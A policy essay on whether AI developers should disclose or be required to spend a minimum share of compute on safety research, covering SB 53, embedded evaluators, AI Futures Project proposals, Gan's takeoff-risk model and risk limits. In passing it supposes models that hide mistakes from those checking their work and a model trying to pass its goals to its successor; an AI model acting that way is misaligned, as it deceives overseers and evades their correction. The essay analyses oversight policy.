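California's SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose how much money, staff or compute they devote to safety. Its disclosure rules, in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, require a large developer of frontier models to publish a framework that describes how it handles ten matters, such as testing for catastrophic risks, using outside evaluators and protecting unreleased models from theft. Another of the ten is internal governance, where a company could describe its safety staffing but could also just list its committees. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. Normally every three months, it must send the state a summary of how it has assessed the risks from models it uses internally.

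New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, likewise covers safety plans and incident reports, not budgets. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer, because companies that sign its safety chapter commit to giving the people responsible for managing severe risks appropriate staff, money and compute. But the code doesn't set an amount, and a company can comply without publishing a safety share.

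Dean and Larsen want companies to include their compute breakdown in their SB 53 frameworks as a first step. This would have some legal force, because a company must comply with its own framework and must not make materially false statements about its compliance. If the framework promised a breakdown every two weeks and the company quietly stopped after three months, it would break the law.

The protection is limited, though. The ban on false statements exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption would probably protect a company whose reviewers gradually loosen their standard for what counts as safety research. A company may also redact trade secrets, although it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. It can also drop the promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification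 within 30 days.

Federal law could also remove this channel. A House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft would also override them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). If either override covered SB 53, companies would need a new place to make disclosures backed by a penalty.

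### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough because AI is advancing so fast. The company plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. Anthropic wants them to verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as its compute allocation. According to Amodei, the evaluators have begun work.

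An embedded evaluator has a big advantage over an auditor who visits once a year. The evaluator sees project classifications every week and can notice that a team changed its name, or that an unusually large safety experiment started two days before the reporting period ended.

However, the evaluator may find that the records aren't ready. Gan quotes Anthropic's registration statement, in which the company says it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload." The company's 6% estimate relied on best-effort labels for one week. An evaluator might help most at first by getting the company to keep a proper log.

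Evaluators also need the right to publish. When METR reviewed the pace of AI research at Anthropic in 2026, the company could redact anything that wasn't public. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it had removed information that could speed up other developers. This is sensible for research secrets, but a company could hardly use that reason to withhold a safety share.

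Evaluators may also depend on AI companies for money or access. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, but the companies give it access and free use of their models, as Chan and Huamani report. A company that disliked an evaluator's conclusions could decline to invite the evaluator back. Amodei wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, which would help if the law took the choice of evaluator away from the company.

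In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, according to Gan. Internal teams would check the controls, independent auditors would assess them, and a board committee would oversee the results. The accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research.

### From a third of budgets to a quarter of compute

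Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers made the best-known proposal for a minimum in a 2023 preprint, later published in *Science* in 2024. They called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI's 20% pledge, made a few months before the preprint, covered only that company's work on one problem.

A third of the *budget* would include salaries, so it could pay for theorists as well as GPUs. "Ethical use" also includes work on bias and fairness, which a count limited to catastrophic risks would leave out. A company could therefore meet the proposal's one-third target while doing little work on large-scale accidents.

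The 2026 proposals concern compute and also aim to slow down capabilities research. AI Futures Project proposes that the government require frontier companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. Companies could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to AI safety nonprofits. The remaining 5% would be available for capabilities research.

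The 25% may look less demanding than a third, but it is a share of all compute and not just of research. Take Dean and Larsen's invented company before its slowdown, which uses 68% of its compute for R&D:

| | Safety research | Capabilities research | Safety share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rule | 4% | 64% | 6% |
| A third of R&D | 23% | 45% | 33% |
| AI Futures Project's minimums | 25% | 5% | 83% |

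The company does about as much safety research under either proposal, but nine times as much capabilities research under the first.

AI Futures Project calls its proposals tentative and spent less than a week on them. It proposes starting with a safety minimum of about 5%, which it considers low enough that it wouldn't matter much if companies used all of it for capabilities. The government would raise the minimum toward 25% once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety progress without too much capabilities progress. It would also measure the companies' best models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the minimums if capabilities were growing too fast or too slowly.

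No such minimum seems close to becoming law in the United States. Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026), but press accounts of the leading proposals don't mention a required share for safety. Amodei's five principles for legislation don't include one either, although they include speed limits on AI that improves itself. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

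### Publishing results instead of classifying them

A regulator who enforces a minimum for safety compute would normally have to decide which projects are safety research. AI Futures Project thinks this would be very difficult, because the company knows much more about its projects than the regulator does, and most projects will probably be mixed work. Its solution, which it credits to Evan Hubinger, is to require companies to publish everything they do with the safety compute. An auditor would then only have to check that they had published it.

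The argument depends on how much a company gains by keeping a finding secret. Suppose one of four equal competitors can spend $10 million of compute on an experiment that would improve its models. If it keeps the finding to itself, it earns an extra $30 million. If it has to publish, the others copy the finding and competition reduces the gain to $4 million each. The company would make a profit of $20 million by running the experiment in secret but lose $6 million by running it in public, so it has no reason to use its public compute for capabilities.

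This argument has a problem once the minimum is in force, because the company must then spend the $10 million on published research and can't save it by skipping the experiment. If a safety finding would bring it $1 million in goodwill and a published capabilities finding would bring it $4 million, it will prefer the capabilities finding. It will hesitate only if it minds helping its competitors, who each gain $4 million without paying for the research. In a close race it probably does mind, but a company that is far behind, or that cares more about the speed of the whole field than about its own position, may not.

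Publication still has advantages. It makes flagrant cheating easy to notice, since anyone can see when a "safety" paper is about faster training. It also makes safety findings available to every company, including those that would not have paid for the research. And it would greatly reduce the selective publication that makes paper counts unreliable, at least for safety research that uses this compute.

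The objection to requiring publication is that companies would keep their best models and methods out of any experiment they had to publish. Suppose a company wants to know whether its newest model hides mistakes from the people who check its work. If publishing the experiment would reveal the model's architecture, the company may run it on an older model that doesn't hide mistakes. Even if the company published every detail of that experiment, readers would learn little about the newest model.

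AI Futures Project proposes a compromise in which companies would publish all results and, by default, all code, but could withhold some things with prior approval, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions. The auditors would have full access to the records and would make sure that any capabilities progress became public. This seems workable, but it brings back part of the original difficulty, because auditors have to recognize capabilities progress to refuse a request to hide it. They would face this question only for the redactions, though, and not for every project.

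AI Futures Project considers another option about as good as its own proposal: a minimum amount of compute for safety research that need not be published. Auditors would check that the compute went to safety research, estimate how much the findings would improve the company's leading models, and adjust the minimum to match. This would allow experiments on the newest models, but it depends much more on the auditors' judgment.

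### Gan's model of who should give up compute

Gan's economic model compares taking extra compute for safety from customers with taking it from capabilities research. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can do all of a company's coding and ends when AI outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, with 50% of compute going to capabilities research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, the period lasts 18 months.

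The speed of capabilities research is proportional to the square root of the compute it gets, and better models also make it faster. The company's total compute doubles every six months. If capabilities research gets a constant share *x*, the length *T* of the takeoff period in months follows from

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83/√(*x*/50%).

Cutting *x* from 50% to 25% lengthens the period from 18 months to only about 22. The company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages, which makes up for part of the cut.

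Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that reduces the danger from then on. The danger of catastrophe in any month is

(*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the danger of having a model of the current capability around for another month, and *k* is the danger of each further step in capability. Slower progress reduces danger by giving safety knowledge more time to accumulate before the most dangerous models arrive, but increases it by adding months of exposure to each model before then. The monthly dangers add up to a total *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

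A regulator then looks for the division of compute that makes catastrophe least likely, subject to two limits. Customers can lose services worth no more than 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. No capability can arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the company. If the extra safety compute comes entirely from customers, the results are:

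| Policy | Safety share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 58% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5% by the halfway point | 51% |

Spending the compute early helps a lot because knowledge gained at the start protects against everything that follows. Customers also lose less at that stage, when they have fewer chips and weaker models. Allowing the regulator to cut capabilities research as well improves the best result by less than one percentage point at this budget.

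Gan also reports that if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the twelve-stage policy reduces it to 14%. This is essentially the same result, because the policy cuts the total danger *H* by about 49% in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second.

Whether customers or capabilities research should give up the compute depends on how useful the company's research chips would be to customers after the takeoff period. Cutting research delays the day when the company no longer needs those chips. If customers could use them immediately, the delay would hurt customers a lot, and it is better to take the compute from customers now. If the chips would be little use to them, slowing research does less harm, and research should provide some of the compute. Research should also contribute if the regulator is willing to impose larger losses on customers,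 because losing another chip hurts customers more when they have few left.

The answer also changes if capabilities research starts with more than 64% of compute, because each percentage point taken from it then causes less delay. Gan concludes that Anthropic's extra safety compute should come from capabilities research, because paying customers account for at most 27% of the company's compute spending. But the remaining spending also covers free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

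### What depends on the assumptions

Gan makes clear that the percentages are not forecasts. The 75% and the 18 months come from an example that AI Futures Project made up to illustrate its proposals. More importantly, Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. This implies that one year of safety research at the 5% share removes 64% of all later danger. If research is assumed to be that effective, it isn't surprising that doing more of it helps. Nobody has measured such an effect for real safety research.

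The model also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. When Gan tested a version in which the danger continues, a constant policy chosen for the same 11.5% budget left the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

The advice to spend safety compute early also assumes that, by the end of the period, AI makes capabilities research ten times faster for the same compute but doesn't make safety research any more productive. Gan shows that safety's share of compute should fall over time relative to customers' share unless safety research becomes at least 3.2 times as productive by the end. If AI sped up both kinds of research tenfold, it could make sense to save some of the safety compute for later.

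AI Futures Project and Gan disagree about when a slowdown is most valuable. AI Futures Project thinks it is late in the period, when the AI systems available to help with safety are smartest and going too fast is most dangerous. In Gan's calculations, when slowing capabilities research is worthwhile, it is mostly early on, because an early delay postpones every later danger. How much AI will help safety researchers therefore matters for deciding when to require a minimum, as well as how high to set it.

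Gan's formula can also give a rough estimate of how AI Futures Project's minimums would affect the takeoff period. With 5% of compute for capabilities research, the period would last about 33 months, a delay of 15 months, which is over Gan's 12-month limit. If the published safety research helped capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, as AI Futures Project guesses, the period would last about 28 months, and the delay of about 10 months would be within the limit. Whether the United States keeps its lead under the rule could therefore depend on the amount of mixed work.

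Gan reaches a similar conclusion about which uncertainty matters most. A regulator who has to fix the shares in advance can do almost as well as one who knows how productive safety research will be. Not knowing whether safety research also advances capabilities raises risk much more, by up to 5.9 percentage points in one of the main cases. This suggests that a regulator should spend its money on measuring mixed work before estimating how much danger each safety project removes. Gan's model assumes that the regulator can see how the company uses its compute and can enforce the shares, so it doesn't address the measurement problem.

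### Arguments about minimum shares

Requiring a minimum share of compute for safety research rewards companies for how much compute they use rather than for their results. A company that solved an important problem with a tenth of the expected compute would still have to use the other nine-tenths to meet the minimum, and compute used to pad experiments would count as much as compute used to test new ideas. The regulator could check for obvious waste, but it would then be judging the quality of research, which the minimum was meant to avoid.

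A compute minimum also favors research that needs a lot of compute. Under a 25% minimum, a company can't make up for a shortage of GPU-hours by hiring 50 theorists. It might even move staff from promising projects that need little compute to projects that need more, so the rule would affect which safety problems people study. Donating compute to nonprofits helps only a little, because the donation still pays for chips and not for staff.

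Small companies might find the rule especially hard to follow. Suppose that keeping the logs and paying the auditors costs $5 million a year. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Gan, so the cost would be about 0.02% of a year's spending at that rate. For a company that spends $100 million a year on compute, it would be 5%. A quarter of a small company's chips may also be too few for useful experiments on large models. Exempting small companies is the obvious answer, and California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) already places most of its duties on large developers only. But its legislative findings accept that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may then need further legislation.

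One practical problem is that minimums of 70% and 25% leave only 5% of compute for everything else. After its slowdown, Dean and Larsen's invented company has 7% of its compute idle and uses 11% for safeguard classifiers. It couldn't meet both minimums unless the rule left idle chips out of the total and counted the classifiers as part of serving customers. If the classifiers had to come out of the last 5%, the company would have a strong reason to weaken them, which would make its products easier to misuse.

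One argument for requiring a minimum share of compute for safety is that competition discourages companies from acting alone. A company that gives a quarter of its compute to safety may fall behind one that gives 2%, but if all companies have to give a quarter, none loses its position. The minimum is also the same for every company, so a government can't easily use it to punish one it dislikes. AI Futures Project adds that a bribed official who overlooks forbidden use of compute is easier to catch than one who distorts a judgment about risk.

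These seem like good reasons to try a low minimum, but they don't justify any particular figure. AI Futures Project recommends that the government and companies first test a minimum of 5–20%, because nobody has worked out the details of the publication rule in practice.

### Regulating the risk directly

The main alternative is to limit the danger a company creates and let the company decide how to stay within the limit. In the AI Futures Project's version, several outside assessors with the same access as an employee would each estimate the chance that a company's operations will lead to a catastrophe over a given future period. The government would combine the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and might require each company to keep its combined estimate below 1% per month.

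That figure comes from the same made-up example as Gan's 75%. AI Futures Project supposes that risk regulation could reduce the total risk to 40%. Dividing that 40% among three companies over 18 months gives just under 1% per company per month, and a longer period would require a lower monthly limit. AI Futures Project considers the number enormously high. For comparison, American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour.

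A risk limit gives companies credit for measures that a minimum safety share does not count. If a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, the best response is to stop using the model, and that takes no research compute. A company might also choose a design that is ten times less efficient but easier to monitor. That choice would help it meet a risk limit but would not count toward a minimum safety share.

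A risk limit needs assessors who can estimate the chance of something that has never happened and who can withstand pressure from companies that want a lower estimate. Two competent assessors might put the same company at 0.2% and 5%. A government hostile to a particular company could also choose assessors who would find against it. And a monthly limit gives companies little reason to pay for research that will reduce danger only after several years. AI Futures Project considers a well-run risk limit the best of its options but acknowledges these weaknesses. The weak incentive for long-term research is a good argument for keeping a modest safety minimum even if risk limits prove workable, since that research is what companies would otherwise be most likely to cut.

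The proposals in Congress are closer to this approach. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes talks on a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan, the draft would also let the government block unsafe models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. OpenAI has asked for mandatory testing before release, independent assessment and incident reporting, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026).

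Safety shares could still be useful under a duty of care. If a company claimed to have taken reasonable steps, the commerce secretary could ask how many people and how much compute it had assigned to a known danger. The company would have to explain a very low figure, but a high one wouldn't by itself prove compliance. The company would therefore have less reason to inflate the figure than if it had to meet a fixed 25% requirement.

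The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes something between a permanent minimum and a risk limit. In its report on automated AI research, IFP suggests identifying in advance which activities would pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and talent from those activities to serving customers, safety research, or making society more resilient. Until then, the company could divide its resources as it liked.

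This would spare companies the cost of a minimum if the feared acceleration never came, which is one of IFP's criteria for a good policy. But companies would have to start disclosing compute figures regularly well before anyone needed to enforce the minimum. A regulator who starts collecting these figures only after a company crosses the threshold won't know the company's earlier safety share, and so can't tell how much it has changed.
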